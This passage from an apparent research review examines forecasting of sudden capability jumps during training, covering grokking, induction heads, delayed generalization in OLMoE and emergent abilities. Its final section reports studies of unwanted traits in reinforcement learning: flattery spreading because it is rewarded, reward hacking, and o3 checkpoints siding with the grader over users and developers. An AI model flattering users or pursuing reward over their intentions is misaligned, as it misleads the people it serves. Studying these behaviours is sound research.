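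On the digits, the best forecaster combined several measurements chosen for their connection to the mechanism. With new seeds, its warning typically came 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay, and it gave no false alarms in runs that had settled into the wrong structure. On runs trained after the forecasting rule had been finalized, the median lead was 18,000 steps, against a pass mark of 5,200.

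Then he fitted the forecasters on ordinary runs only and tested them on runs with interventions. A forecaster based on the weight norm alone now had a median lead of zero, because the interventions held the norm at values at which ordinary runs never generalized. The combined forecaster also failed, because its low false-alarm rate depended on measurements related to the norm, which the interventions had made misleading. A simpler probe that used only the content of the network's internal representations still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms wherever failing runs looked like successful ones.

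He recovered much of the warning by combining the simple probe with a window of weight norms in which generalization is possible. He took the window's limits from his earlier experiments instead of fitting them to the new data. This forecaster gave 12,400 steps of warning under the interventions, or 53% of the delay, and missed no onset. Thresholds fitted to the digits failed on arithmetic, and vice versa.

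No forecaster met the 5% limit on the arithmetic tasks. Some networks built the complete structure of the solution but did not generalize, and they showed more apparent progress than the successful networks did before their jumps. Mehendale and Chopra's measure of periodic structure had the same fault.

A spectral probe that needed no labels had the most impressive lead time, 34,200 steps in validation, but it then failed a confirmation test whose criteria Howe had set in advance. It gave false alarms in fresh runs that could not generalize, and when Howe looked at individual runs, he found that it responded mostly to the intervention and not to the approaching jump. When an intervention changes how soon networks generalize, a probe can appear to forecast the jump just by detecting the intervention.

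### Induction heads

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Induction heads are attention heads that help it to continue a pattern that has already appeared. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. The circuit has two parts and works in three steps:

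1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer compares the current token with this stored information at every earlier position. The position of "Dursley" matches, so the head attends to it.
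3. The head copies what it finds there, which raises the logit for "Dursley".

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones. Researchers can therefore detect it by showing a model a random sequence twice and measuring how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the current one the first time. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit because its attention heads score each earlier token without using the token before it, which the match depends on.

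*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which was about 1% to 2% of the way through for the large models. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. The paper measured this by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then hardly changed. The training loss showed a small bump at the same time.

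Predictions for individual words changed as expected from the circuit. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The two changes coincide, but that does not prove that one caused the other. Deleting the induction heads from small models without neuron layers removed almost all of their in-context learning. As Barez and colleagues point out, though, deleting a head shows only that the model needs it at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation produced the ability. Olsson and colleagues tested whether it did by changing the architecture so that each head could match on a blend of a token and its predecessor, which does the previous-token head's job within one layer. One-layer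 models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment is convincing for small models but weaker for large ones, where other circuits might form at the same time.

The experiment also suggests why a previous-token head might give warning of an induction head. In an ordinary model, the induction head has nothing to match against until a previous-token head supplies the information, so the previous-token head comes first. Hoogland and colleagues saw this order in their language model with three million weights. The previous-token heads strengthened from about step 6,500, and the induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Even before step 6,500, the heads that would later make up the circuit had begun to read and write in the same directions.

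The emergence of induction heads is not strictly grokking, because Olsson and colleagues never showed a model the same training text twice. Onset is therefore the step at which the ability first crosses a threshold, as with sparse parity on fresh batches.

### A forecast from the training settings

It is possible to estimate the onset before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models, including six from Pythia, a family of public models with published checkpoints:

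onset step = e^13.26 / (B^0.369 × C^0.616)

Here B is the batch size (text chunks per training step) and C is the context size (tokens per chunk). With 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,900 steps, or 47 million tokens. Doubling the context size reduces the number of steps by 35%, and doubling the batch size reduces it by 23%. Model size made no detectable difference between 50 million and 6.9 billion weights.

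The team reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens. This overstates the formula's accuracy. The number of tokens is the number of steps times B times C, so the predicted and observed values share a factor, BC, that varies widely. Their cross-validation is a fairer test because it uses steps. Formulas fitted to 28 of the models explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the other seven.

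For the Pythia models' settings, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 400 steps, or 0.85 billion tokens. Howe found no sign of induction in Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens and a fully formed circuit at the next public checkpoint, near 2.1 billion. The forecast was therefore at least a fifth too early, even though the formula was based partly on Pythia data.

Aoyama and colleagues also found that induction heads never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. In another experiment, they controlled how often tokens repeated from earlier in the text, and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before. When 10% of tokens were repeats, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. Too little repetition makes copying useless, so the data alone can prevent the heads from forming.

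The formula predicts the same onset for every run with the same settings, but the actual onset varies with the random seed. With three seeds at each of six settings, the standard deviation of the onset ranged from 2% to 15%. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* argues that nobody can predict exactly when an ability will appear in a single run, partly because the timing depends so much on the random starting weights. Howe tested whether a signal from inside the run could account for the differences between seeds.

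### The previous-token head as a warning

Howe examined five public Pythia models and found that previous-token attention rose before induction. Howe measured each model's previous-token score, the share of attention that its strongest early previous-token head gives to the preceding token. At 1.07 billion tokens this score had reached 0.37, about ten times its baseline, while the corresponding induction score was only 0.019. Two other model families showed the same order. But all five Pythia models share a batch size and context size, and all five jumped at the same checkpoint, so comparing them cannot show whether an earlier warning means an earlier jump.

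To test that, he trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token's probabilities depend on the previous token, and stretches of text repeat at varying distances. Thirty were two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds. Ten more trained on the same language without repetition, so they had no reason to learn copying. The last five had one layer and could not form the circuit. The onset was the step at which a model's advantage on repeated random sequences reached 2 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) in two consecutive tests. An advantage of 2 nats makes the right token about seven times as likely.

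All 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm was triggered when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10, which happened 825 to 1,125 steps before onset. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the training steps before onset. The rank correlation between alarm and onset, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the runs, was 0.977.

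A rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation. Even though Howe chose its best threshold in hindsight, its median lead was only 50 steps, and one alarm came 25 steps late. It ranked the runs correctly because it detected each jump as it happened. The early, gradual improvement in copying before the jump was unrelated to the jump's timing (a rank correlation of −0.03), so in this language testing the ability did not usefully predict when the jump would happen either.

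None of the 15 blocked runs set off the alarm. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score never exceeded 0.061. This surprised Howe, who had predicted that the head would form anyway and cause false alarms. In such a simple language, the current token is enough to predict the next one as well as possible, so a model gains nothing by attending to the token before it.

He then used split-conformal calibration to turn the alarm into a forecast with a margin of error. This method makes forecasts for one group of runs, records the errors, and chooses a margin that covers a set share of them, in this case 90%. The resulting forecast, that the onset would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, was right for all 15 runs outside the calibration group. Someone who knew only the earlier onsets would have needed an interval of 1,750 steps to cover all 30 runs, almost six times as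 wide. The forecast clearly improves on predicting the average, which many forecasts of grokking do not.

### Blind tests

The 15 runs came from the same batch as the calibration runs, so a stricter test required new runs. Howe fixed the alarm threshold and the interval, changed the training setup, and scored the rule once on each new set of runs.

| Change from the original setup | Rank correlation | Median lead | Onsets inside the interval | False alarms |
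|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 0.988 | 1,012 steps | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New language with different token statistics | 0.952 | 988 steps | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

He had expected the fixed interval to be the part most likely to fail, since fitted thresholds had not carried over between the grokking tasks. It succeeded because the two settings he changed happened to have little effect on how long the models took to acquire the ability.

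### A language built to cause false alarms

The alarm's clean record on blocked runs also depended on the language, so Howe designed a "trap" language in which the token before the current one also helps to predict the next. A previous-token head helps a model trained on this language whether or not anything repeats. Before training, he predicted that the alarm would fail.

In the trap language, all ten blocked runs set off the previous-token score's alarm, at steps between 650 and 4,400, although none of them could learn to copy. Natural text resembles the trap language in that the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone. The zero false alarms in the simpler language are therefore weak evidence of how the score would perform in an ordinary language model.

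He fixed this by sounding the alarm only when, in the same test, the previous-token score was high and the model had begun to show some advantage on repeated sequences. The copying measure was not reliable alone either, since it briefly gave false signals in two of the ten runs that did acquire the ability. The combined signal gave no false alarms in the ten blocked trap runs or in the ten runs without repetition from the first experiment. In the ten successful trap runs, it put the onsets in the right order and came a median of 1,900 steps early.

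He counts no false alarms for the right signal across the study's 33 blocked runs. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. A rule can have a perfect record on one kind of blocked run and fail on every run of another kind, which may be the more useful lesson.

### From a fixed lead to a ratio

The gap of 825 to 1,125 steps between alarm and onset did not hold when Howe changed settings that affect training speed. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the onset step was much more stable. In 80 runs covering both languages and all the settings, with onsets that varied threefold, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the way to the onset, with a range of 74% to 90%.

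Inverting the extremes gives the final rule:

onset = between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast onset is therefore between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near step 5,950. If it comes at step 50,000 in a slower run, the forecast range is 55,500 to 68,000. The forecast assumes that every stage of learning takes longer by about the same factor in a slower run.

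He noticed the pattern only after looking at the 80 runs, so he fixed the rule before testing it on five runs at a new learning rate. All five onsets fell inside the interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and the new blocked runs set off no alarm. But five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and the test changed only the learning rate.

The ratio rule is also less precise than the fixed rule. For an alarm at step 5,500, about the middle of the range in the original 30 runs, it gives an interval of 1,375 steps, compared with 300 for the fixed rule. The onsets of those 30 runs all fell within 1,750 steps of each other, so the ratio adds little for someone who has already trained many models with the same settings. It is more useful when the settings are new. Howe doesn't know why the ratio is near 84%. He suspects that different things the model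 could learn compete for the gradient, but he has not tested this.

### One ability in small models

These are the strongest forecasts of a sudden change in training so far, because they have a false-alarm rate, margins of error and tests on unseen runs. However, they cover one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The method also requires a lot of prior knowledge. Researchers had to reverse-engineer the induction circuit to learn that a previous-token head comes first, and the combined signal also needs a test of copying. Howe acknowledges that no comparable precursor is known for most abilities that people worry about in large models.

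Blocked runs are another obstacle, because a laboratory trains its largest model only once and has no second copy in which the ability cannot form. He argues that blocking an ability, by removing the data or the parts of the model it needs, could in principle work at any size. But training such models would be expensive, and removing the right data is hard when nobody knows which data the ability depends on.

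Some independent evidence suggests that the order of events holds in larger models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined ten checkpoints from each of three public language models with about a billion active weights. Most of the final induction heads were already detectable within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Xu also measured how many directions the output of each sampled induction head spans. For every head, this measure had risen at or before the checkpoint where the head began to work. But Xu chose these heads from the finished models and had no blocked runs. Also, a signal that rises at the same checkpoint as the ability gives no warning.

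Xu also found that the circuit keeps changing after it forms. Only about a third of the heads in the early or final circuit were in both, because some early heads faded and others joined late. The ability can also weaken, as Howe found in the smallest Pythia model, where the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training. Forecasting when an ability will appear therefore does not guarantee that it will last until the end of training.

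Nobody appears to have replicated or publicly challenged the study. It has a single author, Howe, and the only record that he set the rules in advance is in his own repository. He also acknowledges that he changed his mind about some measures after seeing results. For example, he had planned to compare forecasters by rank correlation alone, but dropped that plan when the loss rule tied with the previous-token head on that measure despite giving almost no warning. A replication would be cheap, because he ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card.

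## Delayed generalization in the pretraining of large language models

Howe could train dozens of models because they had two layers and learned an artificial language. A company pretrains a large language model once, on a huge amount of text, and the model sees most of that text a single time. Li, Fan and Zhou looked for grokking in this setting in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) and gave more detail in the conference version, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026). They studied OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from the whole of pretraining. They used ten of these checkpoints, evenly spaced between steps 5,000 and 1,100,000.

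### What counts as memorized

A network that learns modular addition has memorized its training pairs when it answers all of them correctly. No language model predicts every token of ordinary text, so Li and colleagues defined memorization by the loss. They drew 10,000 passages from the training data in each of four areas (math, code, commonsense and chemistry) and counted a passage as memorized from a given checkpoint if, there and at every later one,

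loss ≤ ε and |loss − loss at the final checkpoint| ≤ 0.05.

They set ε separately for each area so that 20% to 25% of the passages counted as memorized before the end of the run. For chemistry, they tried values from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 14%, and at 1.5, about 22%.

A passage meets this criterion if the model already predicts it about as well as it ever will, even if the model has not stored or seen it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on some training data can settle before the model reaches that data, and that earlier studies might have called this generalization. The criterion also depends on the final checkpoint, so nobody could apply it during training.

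The team measured generalization by testing each checkpoint on benchmark questions in the same four areas. Because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, the team first gave each one a short round of instruction tuning, which is extra training on example questions and answers. They counted a question as learned from the checkpoint at which the model began to answer it correctly and made at most one later error.

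The team then grouped the passages by the step at which the model memorized them, and the questions by the step at which it learned them. They paired the groups whose texts were most similar in meaning, as measured by a separate model. They show four pairs for math.

| Passages memorized at step | Matching questions learned at step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
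| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, accuracy rises steeply long after the loss on the passages has flattened. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because it happens to different groups at different times rather than to the whole model at once.

The method would produce much of this pattern even without grokking. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by when the model began to answer them correctly, so each group's accuracy has to rise steeply at that step. The delays are also less surprising than they look, because the four pairs start from passages memorized early, and the model learned most question groups later. With nine groups on each side, random matching would pair all four passage groups with later question groups about 21% of the time. The team reports no comparison with random matching. Their shortest delay is one interval between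 checkpoints, the smallest the method can detect.

### Routes through the experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of its 16 layers, a router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues expected that as a model learned general rules, it would send related passages along increasingly similar routes, and they defined two measures to test this.

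Pathway distance measures how much the experts used for two passages differ. For each passage and layer, the program lists the experts in order of routing weight until they account for 70% of the total, then joins the lists from all layers. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one passage's list into the other's. Suppose one passage uses experts 3, 1 and 5 in the first layer and 9 and 1 in the second, while another uses 3 and 5, then 9 and 2. Deleting expert 1 from the first passage's first layer and replacing expert 1 with expert 2 in its second layer makes the lists equal, so the distance is 2.

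Pathway consistency describes a single passage. Each expert has its own list of numbers in the router's weights, and averaging these lists by routing weight gives the passage a position at every layer. The measure compares the positions at neighboring layers by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction:

C = 1 − average of (similarity / largest similarity)

With similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, C is 1 − (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.25. A low C therefore means a smooth route, as the paper notes. But the paper also reports that C rises as routes become smoother, so one of the two statements must have the wrong sign.

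Pathway distance was low at the start, when nearly all passages took the same route. It then rose, and later fell within groups of passages that the model had memorized, even though the loss on those passages had stopped changing. The changes were small, and the average distance over all four areas stayed between roughly 525 and 555 for the whole run. The distance between math and code passages did not fall steadily, which is evidence that the model was not simply changing how it balanced work across all its experts.

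The team then correlated both measures with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints.

| Correlation with accuracy | Math | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

### Leading the improvement or accompanying it

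Both measures need only training data and correlate strongly with accuracy. But Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so they could not have revealed an early warning. The reported rank correlations have values consistent with only four to six checkpoints per area. Over so few points, almost any quantity that changes steadily will correlate strongly with rising accuracy. The number of training steps would too, but Li and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

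The best evidence that the measures change before generalization is that pathway distance was already falling in passages memorized at step 125,000, while the model learned the matching math questions only around step 490,000. However, a decline that starts at memorization and continues doesn't indicate when the model will answer the questions correctly. The team set no alarm threshold and reported no lead times or false alarms. On this evidence, the measures change alongside the improvement, but nobody has shown that they forecast it.

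It is also unclear what the measures reveal about a model's computation. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) shows that two inputs use similar experts when the model's internal activity on them is similar, because a router is a linear map. Pathway distance therefore indirectly measures a similarity that researchers could compute directly in any network. *Ban&Pick* (2025) cites evidence from OLMoE and another model that routers converge much earlier than experts, and Li and colleagues found the same in their own analysis. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) points out that stable routing need not mean stable neurons, so a measure based on routes could miss much of what changes late in training.

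Li and colleagues support their measures with a proof that the upper bound on a model's error is lower when its routing is simpler. The proof assumes a fixed router and lazy training, in which the weights barely move, so it does not cover the reorganization that the measures are meant to track.

They also repeated the experiment on a model with 55 million weights and found the same pattern. This time they tested the checkpoints without instruction tuning, which removes one objection. The rank correlations are again based on only about five checkpoints.

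### A closer analogue in grammar

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the OLMoE study because its instruction tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the delay, and because it lacks a validation split of held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples.

For their own experiment, the team built such a split from grammar questions. Each question pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The team extracted the phrase that makes the sentence right or wrong, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and searched for it in their models' training text. Questions whose phrase appeared there word for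 word served as training examples, and the rest as test examples.

The models had 35, 60 or 130 million weights and trained for 2,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100. In five of the six kinds of grammar question that met the team's criteria, the 60-million-weight models reached 80% accuracy on the exposed questions 100 to 900 steps before they did on the unexposed ones. For each kind, the team also randomly divided the questions 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. These divisions rarely produced lags as long, so group size alone probably doesn't explain the delay.

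This is a better test than the OLMoE study, but it doesn't establish that the models first memorized phrases and then learned rules. Phrases that occur in a large body of text tend to consist of common words, and a model may learn to handle common words sooner whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. The random divisions do not control for this. Another problem is that a question counted as exposed if its phrase appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had begun to answer correctly. The team kept only questions that the models learned neither too early nor too late, so the result cannot show how common such delays are.

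The team measured how the model's internal activity differed between the correct and the wrong sentences. These differences spread over more directions after generalization, whereas the weights of networks that grok modular addition come to use fewer. Activity differences and weights are not the same quantity, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a rule such as "falling rank means generalization" carries over from arithmetic to language.

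Neither study found grokking in the strict sense, in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy approaches 100%. "Delayed generalization" is a more accurate name, since the models improved on some material later than on related material. Barez and colleagues take a similar view, accepting that general-purpose language models have behaved in ways conceptually similar to grokking but finding that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

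### Jumps from one model size to the next

Much of the public debate about sudden abilities, including part of Steinhardt's argument, concerned scaling curves, which compare networks of different sizes, each at the end of its training. A training curve instead follows one network over time. A jump in a scaling curve has no onset step, so nobody can watch it approach within a run. The two kinds of jump need not occur together, since an ability can form abruptly during training in models of every size and so show no jump between sizes.

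In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes a standard example, the addition of three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

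Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score answers can create such jumps. Suppose an answer has three digits, all of which must be right, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. A model that scores 1%, 8% or 80% on whole answers then gets 22%, 43% or 93% of single digits right. This digit accuracy improves at a nearly steady rate with the logarithm of model size.

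The objection explains some reported jumps but not all. According to Barez and colleagues, later studies found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism. Krakauer and colleagues would drop abruptness as the criterion for emergence. They reserve the word for cases where a model forms a new, simpler internal representation that supports the ability, which can happen gradually.

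### Predicting abilities from smaller models

If small models improve steadily below the level that ordinary tests detect, measuring that improvement might make the jump in larger models' scores predictable. Shengding Hu and colleagues tried this in 2023 by repeatedly sampling a model's answers until one was right. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts scores zero on most tests, but enough samples can distinguish it from a smaller model that succeeds once in 100,000.

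According to Barez and colleagues, Charlie Snell and colleagues took another approach in 2024 by fine-tuning small models on the target task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They then measured how much this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data and extrapolated to no fine-tuning data. With data from small models alone, their formula predicted whether an ability would have appeared in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That is a short range, considering that the two larger models in the addition example differ more than 13-fold in size alone.

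Both methods start from a known task that already has a test, and neither forecasts the training step at which a transition will occur. Barez and colleagues conclude that forecasting the transitions that matter for safety remains underdeveloped.

### What carries over from small networks

A flat score can also hide internal progress in language models. Barez and colleagues describe two examples. In one, attention heads that track syntax formed before the model's scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these heads delayed the improvement. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge had plateaued. The forecasts of induction heads also rely on an order of events that researchers have seen in larger models.

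The numbers do not carry over to large language models, and neither do some of the conditions that made the small experiments informative. A network trained on modular addition has one rule to learn, whereas a language model acquires many abilities at different times, and their combined effect can be a smooth loss curve in which no single jump is visible. Muckatira and colleagues saw this even in small models, where the training loss fell smoothly while performance on different kinds of grammar questions improved at different times. Sharp changes can also come from many gradual ones. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behavior and only their combined effect was abrupt, so tracking any one head would have shown no sign of a jump.

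In small experiments, researchers can use the variation between random seeds to set a forecast's margin of error. The developer of a frontier model has only one run and cannot measure that variation, though smaller replicas may help estimate it. One study that Barez and colleagues cite compared training runs with different seeds and found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially.

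No frontier developer appears to have published the blocked runs needed to estimate a false-alarm rate, but such runs are possible at a moderate scale. In another study that the survey describes, O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-weight models on the same data, filtered in different ways to remove text related to biological weapons. The models did not acquire that knowledge. The researchers wanted to prevent the models from learning it, but models like these could also serve as the negative controls that Howe recommends. For an ability such as deception, it would be much harder to identify which texts to remove.

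The lack of known precursors is probably the most serious obstacle. Nobody has identified the mechanism behind the abilities that worry people most, such as long-term planning or concealing intentions, and nobody knows whether it would involve one circuit or thousands.

### Two readings of the evidence

Some researchers conclude that sudden jumps in performance can be foreseen in principle, because in the best-understood cases the parts of the mechanism formed before the network's behavior changed. If that is generally true, the remaining problem is to find the right quantity to measure, which should become easier with better tools for examining networks.

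Others point out that researchers nearly always found the progress measure by working backwards from an ability the network had already learned. On this view, hidden progress can be traced after training, but this is little help to someone who doesn't yet know what the network will learn.

The two readings are compatible as far as the existing experiments go, but they disagree about whether anyone can identify the precursor of an ability before a model with that ability exists. The first reading has some support for abilities that smaller models already have, because researchers can study the precursor in those models, fix a rule and test it on a larger run. For abilities that no model has yet shown, the second reading fits the current evidence much better.

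### Forecasting unwanted traits

Recent work on unwanted behavior concentrates on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The worry is that models will pick up traits that nobody intended to reward. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Yuchen et al.) reports that the main changes in the weights follow a nearly straight line. Across 13 language models, weights extrapolated from early checkpoints kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. This is evidence that such training can be smooth and predictable on average, but an extrapolated model could still differ from the fully trained one in a trait that the tests did not measure.

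*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how unrewarded traits spread, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that these earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. The covariance between flattery and reward is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the average reward is 0.54. If each round of training reweights the answers in proportion to their reward, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.032 / 0.54, or about 6 points, to 26%. This happens even if the grader is rewarding something else that tends to accompany flattery. In the paper's toy experiment, a trait with no influence on the reward became more common when it was correlated with the rewarded quality and less common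 when the correlation was negative.

The same arithmetic can produce an apparent jump. If a trait starts in one answer in 1,000 and keeps the same advantage, its share is about 3% after 10 rounds, 46% after 20 and 96% after 30. The log-odds rise by the same amount each round, so someone who could measure the trait while it was rare and knew its advantage would last could forecast the rise. In real training, the advantage can change as the model and the grader's scores change, so the rise may not follow this pattern.

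In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and the team tested it on several models and training setups. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as pursuing reward for its own sake. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. The boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

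*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found some evidence of reward-seeking in a production model, OpenAI's o3. It used four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and gave each checkpoint conflicting beliefs about what its grader and its users or developers wanted. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader, but this trend comes from only four points in one run and has not been tested as a forecast.

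Barez and colleagues also describe a model that predicts future reward hacking, in which a system scores well while the quality of its work falls. The model uses diagnostics such as the grader's uncertainty and the variety of the outputs. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that does not, it ranks them correctly 82% of the time. That is useful for deciding where to look, but if reward hacking is rare, most of its alarms could be false.

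All these approaches need someone to name the trait and measure it. The Price equation also covers only selection among answers the model already gives. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* points out that a trait no answer shows cannot increase through this selection, however well it would be rewarded, so the equation cannot be used to predict when a new trait will first appear.
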